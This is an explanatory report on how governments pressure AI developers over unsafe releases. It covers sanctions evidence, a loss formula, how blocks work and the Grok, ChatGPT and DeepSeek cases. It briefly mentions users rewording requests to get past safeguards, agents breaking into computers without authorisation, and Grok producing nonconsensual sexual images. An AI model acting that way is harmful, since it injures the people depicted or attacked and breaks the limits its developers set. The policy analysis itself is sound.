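# Economic pressure on AI developers and states over unsafe AI releases

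## How economic pressure works and where an AI product can be stopped

Governments can make an unsafe artificial intelligence (AI) product expensive for the company that released it by blocking the service, banning imports or public purchases of it, fining the company, cutting off its supplies or warning the public. Some of these measures can also affect the country that hosts the company. All of them have a longer history in trade sanctions, product-safety law and strategic export controls. They apply unevenly to AI products, because many of these products never cross a border in physical form.

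Economic coercion means imposing or threatening an economic loss to make a company or state change its conduct. The sender is the government, or group of governments, that applies the pressure. The target is the developer or state whose conduct the sender wants to change, and the home state is the country whose law governs the developer directly. "Sender" and "target" come from research on sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) uses them for countries and international organisations. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) adds the condition that the sender must state a demand, so that the target can escape the loss by meeting it. Drezner's targets are states, but in a dispute over an AI product the target is often a company. Its home state may be a bystander, the company's protector or a second target.

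### What the sender wants, and what went wrong

A government that orders internet providers to block a chatbot may want to protect its residents, make the developer fix the chatbot, or deter other developers from careless releases. The same order can serve any of these aims, but each has a different test of success. Protection works if fewer residents are exposed to the harm, even if the developer changes nothing, whereas coercion works only if the developer does something it would not otherwise have done. A small country can therefore protect its residents quite well with a block that barely affects the developer's finances, while a large fine may hurt the developer but leave the product running as before.

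Deterrence is the hardest of these to judge, because the evidence for it consists of releases that never happened. Hufbauer and colleagues leave it out of their scoring for that reason. They do cite one estimate, by Ioana Petrescu, that sanctions on one party to an armed conflict made that party, and others near it or of similar strength, 9 to 12 percent less likely to join a different conflict within five years. It is unclear how far this finding applies to software companies.

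In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) similarly distinguishes pressure meant to change a state's behaviour from pressure meant to limit its capabilities whether or not its behaviour changes. Officials seldom say which they intend, and they may not have decided.

"Unsafe" also covers several kinds of failure. A model may produce harmful output, such as instructions for a poison, sexual images of a real person, or advice that pushes a distressed user towards suicide. Its safeguards may fail, so that a user can reword a request and get what the developer meant the model to refuse. An agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment card, may delete files, spend money or break into another organisation's computers without authorisation.

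The right measure for a government depends largely on where the victims are. Cutting off access helps protect people from a chatbot's bad advice, because the people who follow it are users. But a person shown in a faked image may not be a user, and an agent on a foreign server can break into a hospital whose staff have never opened the product. Blocking the product in the hospital's country does little to protect the hospital, so the developer or its home state has to act.

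### The route from developer to user

Several companies are involved when someone types a question into a chatbot app. The developer trained the model and holds its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer or a cloud company runs the model in data centres, which may be in another country, and the user's internet provider carries the question there. An app store supplied the app, a payment company collects the subscription, and the phone's maker chose which assistant to preinstall. Each of these companies answers to some government, but not always to the one applying economic pressure.

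A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run a copy without a cloud host, an app store or a subscription.

| Point on the route | What a government can do there | Which government can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fine it; order a repair or a withdrawal | The home state; other states where the developer has staff, assets or sales |
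| Cloud host | Order the host to stop running the model; restrict supply of the technology abroad | The state where the data centre stands, or whose law governs the host or supplier |
| Network | Order internet providers to filter the service | The sender, on its own territory |
| App store | Order removal from the national storefront | The sender, if the store does business there |
| Payment | Forbid banks and card networks to handle subscriptions | The sender; states with large financial centres reach further |
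| Device or other product with AI inside | Refuse entry or sale | The sender |
| Buyer | Forbid public bodies to purchase; warn the public | The sender |
| Downloaded copy | Order websites to remove the files; penalise use | The sender, for sites and users within its reach |

A service block stops people in one country from reaching a hosted model, for example through network filtering, app-store removal or an order to the provider. An import ban prohibits bringing in or selling foreign products, software or services, including goods that contain AI. A purchasing exclusion bars public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a given supplier's product. An export control is a rule set by a technology's home state that limits which foreigners may receive it. A public advisory warns about a product or supplier without forbidding its use.

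Governments can also set terms in advance. Under conditional market access, they admit a product, or a country's products, only if stated safety conditions are met. Jurisdictional certification would apply to countries rather than individual firms, and would require an international finding that a country's oversight of AI meets an agreed standard.

The payment row usually gets too little attention. Hufbauer and colleagues give reasons to expect financial sanctions to be easier to enforce than trade sanctions: fewer and larger companies handle the money, regulators already watch those companies, and evasion costs more. The same reasoning should apply to subscriptions, but it applies much less to a free service and hardly at all to a downloaded file.

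Blocking a hosted model puts different pressure on the seller than stopping a cargo at a port. A customs officer who stops a container holds a finite quantity of goods that the seller has already paid to make. Apart from any spoilage, the goods stay as they were when inspected, and each week in the warehouse adds storage costs. The developer of a hosted model has no stock to store. It loses business in that country while the block lasts, but it saves the computing those users would have consumed and can resume service soon after the order ends. It can also change the model overnight. A regulator may therefore have tested a version that no longer exists, but compliance can be fast because a repair can reach every user without a recall. Some users will find another path to the same servers, which produces leakage, the share of use or revenue that survives a restriction because people get around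 it.

An open-weight model is harder to stop than a cargo. Blocking one download does not reduce the number of copies already in circulation, and anyone who holds a copy can make more. The developer may earn nothing from any of them, which would leave a sender little revenue to threaten.

### What a threatened loss is worth to a developer

Hufbauer and colleagues reduce a successful sanction to one condition: defiance must cost the target more than it thinks compliance would. For an AI developer, a simple formula gives a rough idea of the cost of defiance. It is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data:

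L = p × T × m × R + S

L is the expected loss, p is the chance that the sender applies the measure, T is how long the measure lasts in years, m is the sender country's share of the developer's revenue, and R is the developer's yearly revenue. S is losses elsewhere, weighted by how likely they are, for example from customers in other countries who leave or regulators who copy the measure. The developer gives way if L exceeds the cost of complying.

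Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, and a country that accounts for 2 percent of its sales is certain to block it for one month. Then p is 1, T is one twelfth, m is 0.02, and the loss before S is about $33 million. If the developer thinks there is only a one in four chance that the country will impose the block, the figure drops to about $8 million. If the block is certain and lasts a full year, the figure is $400 million.

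Whether losing $33 million to a block is enough to make a developer comply depends on what the government demands. If a $10 million repair to a filter would satisfy the government, the developer should make the repair. But if the government wants the developer to withdraw its leading model everywhere for a month, and that model brings in a third of revenue, complying costs about $560 million. The block will not persuade the developer to do that.

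S can change the answer. If the block leads customers worth 10 percent of worldwide sales to suspend their contracts for a month, the developer loses another $167 million, five times the direct loss. A sender with a small market therefore relies mostly on how others respond, which it has very little control over.

The formula overstates the sender's leverage in two ways. It counts lost revenue, but the lost profit is smaller because a developer that serves fewer queries also spends less on computing. It also treats the whole loss as avoidable, although only the part that compliance would prevent gives the developer a reason to comply. Compliance cannot recover money lost last month, and a permanent ban with no stated route back gives the developer no reason to repair anything for that market. Such a ban may still be right for the country's residents because it protects them, but the government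 should not expect it to make the developer comply.

### Evidence from sanctions between states

The best available evidence on whether economic pressure changes conduct comes from sanctions between states, because no comparable body of cases exists for AI developers. Hufbauer and colleagues collected 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and split some of them by target, goal or phase to get 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how fully the sender got the result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A 9 means only that the sender got part of what it wanted and that sanctions made a substantial contribution. Seventy observations, or 34 percent, scored 9 or more.

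Success rates differed widely by goal. Senders that wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded in 22 of 43 observations, or 51 percent, while attempts to change a regime or another major policy succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Successful sanctions also cost the target more, averaging 3.3 percent of national product compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. The month-long block in the example costs the invented developer 0.17 percent of a year's revenue. The country with 2 percent of sales would have to keep its block up for about 20 months to reach 3.3 percent, though this comparison gives only a sense of scale because revenue and national product measure different things.

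Elliott, who co-wrote the book, is cautious about these patterns, pointing out in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the data rest on qualitative judgments, the cases differ a great deal, and the statistical models fit loosely (the pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of fit, is below 0.25).

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, argues that the count is far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes that the 1990 edition of the same study claimed among 115 cases and accepted five, about 4 percent of all the cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession followed the threat or use of sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, including foreign-backed coups, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and judged three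 indeterminate. One of the claimed successes was the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925, but Pape notes that the League had rejected economic sanctions and chosen a naval demonstration.

This dispute is partly about causes and partly about which cases to count. The argument about force has little bearing on a software company that faces no military threat, but the exclusion of trade disputes matters more. Pape left them out because a government in a trade dispute weighs one sum of money against another, whereas a target of sanctions weighs money against a political aim. He does not deny that pressure can work in purely economic disputes. A demand that a company repair a safeguard is much more like a trade dispute. A demand that a home state rewrite its AI law, or give up a programme it considers vital to its security, is the sort of political demand that he thinks sanctions almost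 never win.

Drezner studied the very cases that Pape would exclude. He gathered 195 instances in which the United States threatened or imposed economic penalties over foreign trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. Official procedures made these threats public, so he could count the ones that the United States never carried out. Targets made significant concessions in 90 of the 135 cases that ended at the threat (67 percent) and in 25 of the 60 in which the United States imposed the penalty (42 percent). On environmental rules, they did so in 35 of 38 cases that ended at the threat and 20 of 38 in which the penalty was imposed. In trade disputes alone, threats also succeeded more often than imposed penalties, but the difference was not quite statistically significant even at the 10 percent level.

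A government still has to carry out some of its threats, because never doing so drives p in the formula above towards zero. Targets that would rather concede than face the penalty tend to concede early, so the penalty falls on the stubborn ones. Lacy and Niou reach the same result in a game-theoretic model, and add that a sender must sometimes impose sanctions after a threat has failed. Drezner reports that in many of the environmental cases in which Washington did act, the target conceded within days, once it saw that the threat was real.

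A larger dataset suggests a smaller advantage for threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. If success requires the target to give in at least partly, and cases with no known outcome count as failures, senders succeeded 27 percent of the time. Counting negotiated settlements as successes and excluding cases with unknown outcomes raises the rate to 56 percent. Under this broader definition, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage and 314 after imposition, so threats account for many of the successes but not most.

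Narrow sanctions seem to succeed less often than broad ones. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, puts the academic consensus on success rates at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods. A measure against one AI company is also narrow, but it has the advantage of falling directly on the party that can fix the problem, which a ban on luxury goods rarely does.

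In her review for the same institute, Kilcrease judged 20 American cases, from old embargoes to recent technology controls and tariffs, against 11 criteria that analysts commonly associate with success. She picked the cases to vary in tool, period and effectiveness, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. She concludes that a government should decide beforehand what would count as failure, expect the target to adapt, and give more weight to the overall balance of economic power than to any single chokepoint. She also advises keeping pressure below the level at which it hardens the target's resolve, which is hard to reconcile with the advice of Hufbauer and colleagues to apply heavy pressure at the start.

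Past sanctions differ from the AI case most in the balance of power. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the median sender had an economy nearly 105 times the size of the target's, and senders rarely relied on import restrictions alone. A mid-sized country that blocks a foreign chatbot is imposing something close to an import restriction, often on a company from a much larger economy. Hufbauer and colleagues expect a sender in that position to fail unless it cares far more about the outcome than the target does. Partners improve the odds. In Morgan and colleagues' data, 51 percent of multilateral sanctions succeeded on the strict definition, compared with 31 percent of unilateral ones. A month's block by countries that together make up 20 percent of the invented developer's sales would cost it about $333 million, much more than the cost of a new filter.

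## Blocking an AI service inside one country

The more help a government gets from the developer, the more narrowly it can aim a service block.

### Filters, app stores and orders to the developer

Internet providers usually block a service through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a web address into the numeric address of a server. The provider's directory server gives a false answer or none, so the page fails to load. Users can often get around this by choosing another directory server in their phone's settings. Providers can also drop all traffic to the numeric address, which is harder to evade, but many services share addresses with unrelated websites, which also become unreachable. Some providers instead block connections by site name, which is usually sent unencrypted at the start of a connection. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic and sends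 it through a server abroad, gets past all of these filters unless the provider blocks the VPN as well.

Filtering requires only the cooperation of the country's own internet providers, which generally operate under national licences. It can also be very fast. The Philippine telecommunications regulator blocked xAI's chatbot Grok within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). But providers see only encrypted traffic, so they can't distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for a fake nude of a classmate, and have to block both or neither. The problem is worse for a chatbot built into a larger service, because a filter that works by site name has to block the whole service.

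Removal from app stores depends mainly on Apple and Google. It stops new downloads and updates in the national storefront, but installed copies keep working and the website stays open. Removal can take effect within hours if the developer withdraws its own app, but may take much longer if the store's lawyers want a binding order. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the companies to decide whether to remove it.

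The developer can also block local users itself. It can identify them by network address, phone number, payment card or account settings, and it can act within a day. Only the developer can switch off a single function, such as photo editing, and leave the rest of the chatbot running. A government that wants this needs the developer to comply, either willingly or because it fears a harsher measure.

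### The Grok blocks of January 2026

People use Grok through its own website and app, or inside Musk's social network X, where its replies are public. In late 2025, X users began asking it to undress real people in photographs, mostly women but also children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images that sexualised children at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

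Malaysia's dealings with the company are the best documented. According to Wong (2026) in *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, requiring technical and moderation safeguards against unlawful images. X's replies on 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users to report bad images. The commission objected that this did not address risks from the tool's design, and on 11 January it restricted access to Grok until effective safeguards were in place. Two days later, Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil said that the restriction covered only Grok, not the rest of X, and that he was considering legal action (Bernama, *Obscene Content*, 2026).

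Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier, on 10 January. In *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026), an Indonesian official says that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop users making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents. The ministry appears to have acted under its rules for electronic system operators, which are mentioned in VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. The Philippines followed on 16 January and treated the images as a cybercrime and child protection issue. Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok* that Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines acted quickly because they had blocked pornography, gambling and illegal sales before, and so had the laws and routines ready. She adds that all three would restore access only if the company complied with local law and adopted stronger preventive safeguards.

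Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reports that xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers on Thursday 8 January (9 January in Asia by some accounts). On 14 January, X's safety team said in a statement quoted by DW that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. X would also stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

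The announced changes were not fully in place on the afternoon of 15 January, when The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures through X's edit button. The announcement covered only the Grok account and Grok inside X. It left out the separate website and app, which internet providers could filter most easily. Because of these gaps, the promises that X and xAI later made to individual governments mattered.

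In the Philippines, xAI promised to disable the image-manipulation features that could produce deepfakes and to exclude all pornography. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes these as changes for the local market. In Malaysia, X's representatives told the minister on 21 January that the safeguards were already working. Indonesia received a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and an incident-response procedure.

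None of these governments published a test that an outsider could repeat. The Philippines came closest to checking. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports an inter-agency technical assessment before access returned on 21 January. It quotes an official who said his agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied. The article also says the department relied on information from xAI when it concluded that the immediate problem was over.

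Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok* (2026) reports that X had provided explanations and initial confirmation, and that monitoring would follow. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February on the basis of the letter. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, told the state news agency ANTARA that his office would check the measures afterwards and block Grok again if it found violations. The threat of a second block gives a government some leverage over a company that has so far only made promises, provided that somebody keeps testing the product.

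### How much the blocks caused

No government had imposed a block before the subscriber limit of 8 January, so a block can't explain it. The threat of one may have contributed, since Malaysia had sent its first notice on 3 January. Pressure from France and Britain may also have contributed. French ministers had reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had contacted X on 5 January.

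The 14 January change is harder to attribute. It came four days after Indonesia's block and three after Malaysia's, so the blocks may have forced it. But in the same few days, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, the British government said it would outlaw tools that create nude images without consent, and California, where xAI is based, began its own investigation. AP reports that the announcement followed both the bans and the Californian investigation.

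The small sums involved suggest that the blocks were not the main cause. They lasted between five days and about three weeks, in countries that probably account for a small share of xAI's revenue, and Grok was free to use on X. In the earlier formula, T was short and m was low, so any serious pressure had to come from S, the losses elsewhere. Britain threatened a much larger loss. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that X could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue and a court order blocking the site. A block in a market worth 2 percent of a company's sales would have to last five years to cost as much as the maximum fine.

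The form of the change supports the same conclusion. X applied the editing restriction to all users, and based its geographical limits on whether the images were legal, regardless of whether a country had blocked Grok. A company that only wanted to get back into Indonesia and Malaysia could have switched off image editing just in those countries.

The 14 January change would therefore not count as a success for the blocks under Pape's standard for sanctions between states, because other explanations are at least as credible. The Philippine changes more plausibly count, because the government blocked the service two days after X's worldwide announcement and xAI then made promises specific to that market within five days. The blocks also led to meetings and written commitments from a company whose press address was answering journalists with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". The blocks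 probably sped up and extended a retreat that had already begun.

Britain, by contrast, did not block Grok. By October 2026, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), xAI (by then SpaceXAI) had stopped British users of the standalone chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, and had barred its companion characters from sexually explicit conversation. Ofcom had used its legal powers to demand information from X and found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X changed its service. The inquiry gave Britain its own evidence of how the service behaved, which the blocking governments mostly lacked. But after nine months Ofcom still had not decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished when Vergnolle wrote about it in December.

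Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people after the January promises, even when users said the subjects had not consented. A government would therefore have been wrong to assume those promises had fixed the problem.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already tried something similar with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It issued an urgent order on 30 March 2023 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Garante was concerned that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model, gave false information about individuals and did not check users' ages. A data leak ten days earlier had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

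The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. This was not an order to block ChatGPT, but OpenAI could hardly comply while still serving them. It closed ChatGPT to Italian users within about a day and offered refunds to subscribers, although some Italians kept using it through VPNs.

OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April, and about a week later the Garante published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, base its training on consent or "legitimate interest" (a ground the GDPR allows if it does not override people's rights), let people object, and ask returning users to confirm their age. It had until 30 April to meet most of these conditions and until the end of September to introduce a proper age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

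OpenAI met the easier conditions first. It added notices, an age screen and a form through which Europeans, including people who had never used ChatGPT, could object to the use of their data for training. It told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that correcting false statements about a person was technically impossible for the time being, and offered deletion instead. The Garante let the service reopen anyway. Four weeks of exclusion from Italy therefore led OpenAI to add forms and notices, but not to correct false statements, which it did not know how to do.

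### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot app rose to the top of download charts in several countries. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante found the reply completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

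Unlike ChatGPT, DeepSeek did not reopen in the months after the order. It could have written a privacy notice, but to comply it would first have had to accept that European privacy law governed it, which would probably have exposed it to claims across the EU. The company was more accommodating with Italy's competition authority, which asked for less and closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings that its answers could be false.

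South Korea took a gentler approach and achieved more. Its Personal Information Protection Commission advised DeepSeek to suspend its app while it fixed its privacy practices, and DeepSeek agreed. New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025, but existing users could keep using the app and the website stayed open. Bans on government devices were separate. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law.

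The commission investigated in the meantime and reported in April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It had also sent the text of their prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts by then, and the commission recommended that it have those already sent deleted. The app returned to the stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy. DeepSeek had lost new users but kept existing ones, so the pressure was milder than under a full block. Neither country's measure could affect the copies of its model that people had downloaded to their own machines.

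| Case | Legal ground | Time out of service | What changed | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Indonesia | Apparently rules for electronic system operators | 22 days | Written promise of safeguards | Ministry, after reopening |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications and online safety law | 12 days | Company's confirmation of new safeguards | Commission, after reopening |
| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime and child protection law | 5 days | Promise to remove deepfake and pornographic features locally | Inter-agency review, partly on xAI's information |
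| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR | About 4 weeks | Notices, objection form, age screen | Garante, with some deadlines still to run |
| DeepSeek, Italy | GDPR | No return in the months after the order | DeepSeek denied that the law applied | Garante, whose investigation stayed open |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Personal information law | About 10 weeks, new downloads only | End to transfers of prompts; revised policy | Commission, before the app returned |

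### When a block ends in a changed product

Six cases are too few for a statistical test, and regulators and reporters are more likely to publicise a block that ends in a settlement than one that people forget. But the cases differ in ways that make them useful to compare.

The outcome depended heavily on what each government demanded. OpenAI could write a notice in days, and xAI could restrict an image tool without retraining its main model. Both demands were also specific enough for the companies to know when they had met them. Malaysia's first notices were vaguer, asking for "effective" safeguards, and X answered with the complaint procedure it already had. The commission then had to explain why that fell short. A government that can't describe the fix it wants may end up accepting whatever the company offers.

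It also helps if the regulator can reach the company and the company has some reason to respond. X was registered in Indonesia as an electronic system operator, and its representatives met a Malaysian minister. OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, but it wanted to do business there and met the Garante within a week. DeepSeek named a representative in South Korea but disputed the regulator's authority in Italy, so whether a regulator can reach a company depends partly on the company. South Korea may have made cooperation easier by starting with a recommendation, which DeepSeek could accept without a legal fight.

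The evidence that joint action makes a block more effective is weaker. The Grok cases suggest that it does, since three neighbouring countries acted within a week and larger regulators soon followed. But Italy acted alone against ChatGPT, as did South Korea against DeepSeek. The companies may have feared that other countries would follow. European privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Italian order, so OpenAI had good reason to settle the matter before it spread. A small country can hope for the same effect only if other governments would make the same demand.

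None of these blocks tested whether a government could make a developer give up something valuable, because no government asked a developer to withdraw a leading model worldwide or delay the next one. The record supports using blocks to obtain easy fixes, but it gives little reason to expect that a country with a small share of the market could obtain more.

### The objection that blocks punish users

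A block takes the whole chatbot away from everyone, including students and businesses that use it lawfully, to stop what some users do with one function. By 22 January Malaysia's regulator had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). That is a small number for a national restriction, though many victims never learn that an image exists, and others will not report it. Musk objected on free speech grounds and called the British government "fascist" for threatening action.

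A more careful version of the speech objection is that blocking a whole service is too broad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that restrictions on websites should generally target particular content and that general bans on whole sites are not acceptable. Blocking Grok, for example, blocks its text answers about politics along with fake nudes. Governments that can already block pornography and gambling sites can use the same systems against their critics, and a regulator that can order a block in a day can do so before any judge has reviewed the reasons. Trajano also warns that bans may push harmful material towards less regulated services.

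The governments replied that the images themselves violated people's rights. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity and, according to ANTARA, a form of digital violence. Malaysia's commission called its restriction preventive and proportionate. It left the rest of X open and made lifting the restriction conditional on a fix. The commission could also say that it had first asked for something narrower. Only the company could have disabled the image tool and left the chatbot running, and X had twice answered with a reporting procedure.

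That is a good reply for a 12-day block that followed two notices. It gets weaker the longer a block lasts, or if the government never says what would end it. It also depends on the block protecting the people in the photographs, but abusers abroad can still use Grok. The block would help most against abusers in the same country, such as classmates, colleagues and former partners, who may well be the most likely to target someone who is not famous.

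## How much pressure is left when users get around a block

People can get around a country's block on a hosted model because the model keeps running elsewhere, and the developer's servers answer requests that seem to come from a permitted place. Individuals can use a VPN, and those with an employer or relatives abroad may have a foreign account. Resellers buy access where it is legal and sell it in the blocked country. Other companies also build the same model into their own products, which the order may not cover. When OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy in April 2023, they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology.

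Large companies can get around a developer's own block by buying through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell to customers in China, but it has only partly succeeded in keeping them out. It admitted in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted regions were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and it tightened its rules on foreign-owned customers. According to unnamed sources cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the Chinese payments company Ant Financial had given its staff corporate Claude accounts through a network connected to its Singapore entity. Anthropic has also warned investors that its customer checks vary by access channel, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

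### What Italians did when ChatGPT closed

There is no public count of the Italians who kept using ChatGPT after the Garante's order. The best indirect evidence comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which uses data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs and used Tor (a network that hides where a user is) if there had been no order. On the first working day after the order, VPN searches were 52.2 points above the estimate on Google's relative scale, and they averaged 20.6 points above it over the working week. The number of people using Tor's unlisted entry points rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

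These figures show that Italians looked for a way around the order and that some probably found one, but they don't measure what share of users got through. The 52.2 points are a change in a search index, not a percentage of Italy's ChatGPT users. The searches fell back within days, which could mean that people had found what they wanted or had given up. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use itself.

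Hobbs and Roberts found that Chinese users turned to VPNs when their government suddenly blocked Instagram. Someone who installs a VPN to reach one service can use it to reach others, so blocking a popular chatbot could weaken a country's existing blocks on other sites.

### The cost to Italy's own programmers

The order also gave economists a rare chance to measure how much a block harms the country that imposes it. They reached conflicting results using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, much of it public.

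Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 GitHub users, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half from a typical 2.4 percent over the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Users without an affiliation showed no clear change in releases, and neither group showed a clear change on broader measures of activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block.

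That 50 percent figure is out of date because Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the paper. The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and compares the four working days before the order with the four after it. Overall, the amount and quality of work did not change significantly, although the daily chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by about a third. Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the order, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down, though they can't rule out that it had just been a distraction.

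Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week closure to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4 percent in Italy relative to the other two countries during the closure, and by 8.7 percent in the first week alone. Novices lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

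The studies may disagree partly because Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. They also used different comparison countries. The longer study is the better guide to how much work was lost overall because it covers the whole closure, but the effect on novices remains uncertain.

A 6.4 percent drop over about 20 working days amounts to roughly a day and a quarter of normal activity per programmer. That loss is real, but most governments could tolerate it. It was probably small partly because Italians could still use Copilot, and partly because ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy ordered the block. Blocking a product that companies have since built into their daily work, or blocking several products at once, would probably cause a larger loss.

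Both teams point out that evasion makes the effect of losing access look smaller than it is, because the average includes people who never lost access. If 40 percent of the affected programmers had got around the order, a 6.4 percent average drop would mean a drop of about 10.7 percent for the rest. The difference between the first-week drop of 8.7 percent and the 6.4 percent average is not a reliable guide to how many users evaded the order, because the margins of error are wide enough for it to be chance. If the difference is real, nobody evaded the order in the first week, and nothing else changed, it would suggest that about a quarter of users were getting through on average.

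### Cut-price access in China

Unlike most contraband, restricted AI models in China often cost less than the legal product, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that resellers typically charge about 1 yuan for usage that Anthropic would bill at $1, and puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. The customers include students, professors, independent programmers and companies.

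The discount suggests that much of this use earns Anthropic little. Some of the resold access comes from free trial credit, and some from accounts bought with stolen payment cards. In those cases Anthropic pays for the computing and may receive nothing. Some resellers appear to pass off a cheaper model as Claude, and some may sell records of what their customers type.

Qian's evidence supports the prices much better than any claim about the size of the market. It comes from informal conversations and desk research and includes no figures for how many people buy or how much they use. Qian also says that the share of stolen-card accounts is difficult to verify and that nobody has confirmed systematic sales of customers' records. Other reporting also describes widespread use. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, writes that big technology firms and startups in China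 use Claude despite the restrictions. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers said they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code. Neither source gives a number that could be used in a leakage estimate.

Some figures exist for researchers, a small group of users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences whose public code called a language model over the internet. Twenty-one of them, or 23 percent, used at least one unofficial reseller. The team then searched for the same resellers in other public code and eventually identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. The 23 percent figure includes projects from countries with normal access, so the share is probably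 higher among researchers who face restrictions.

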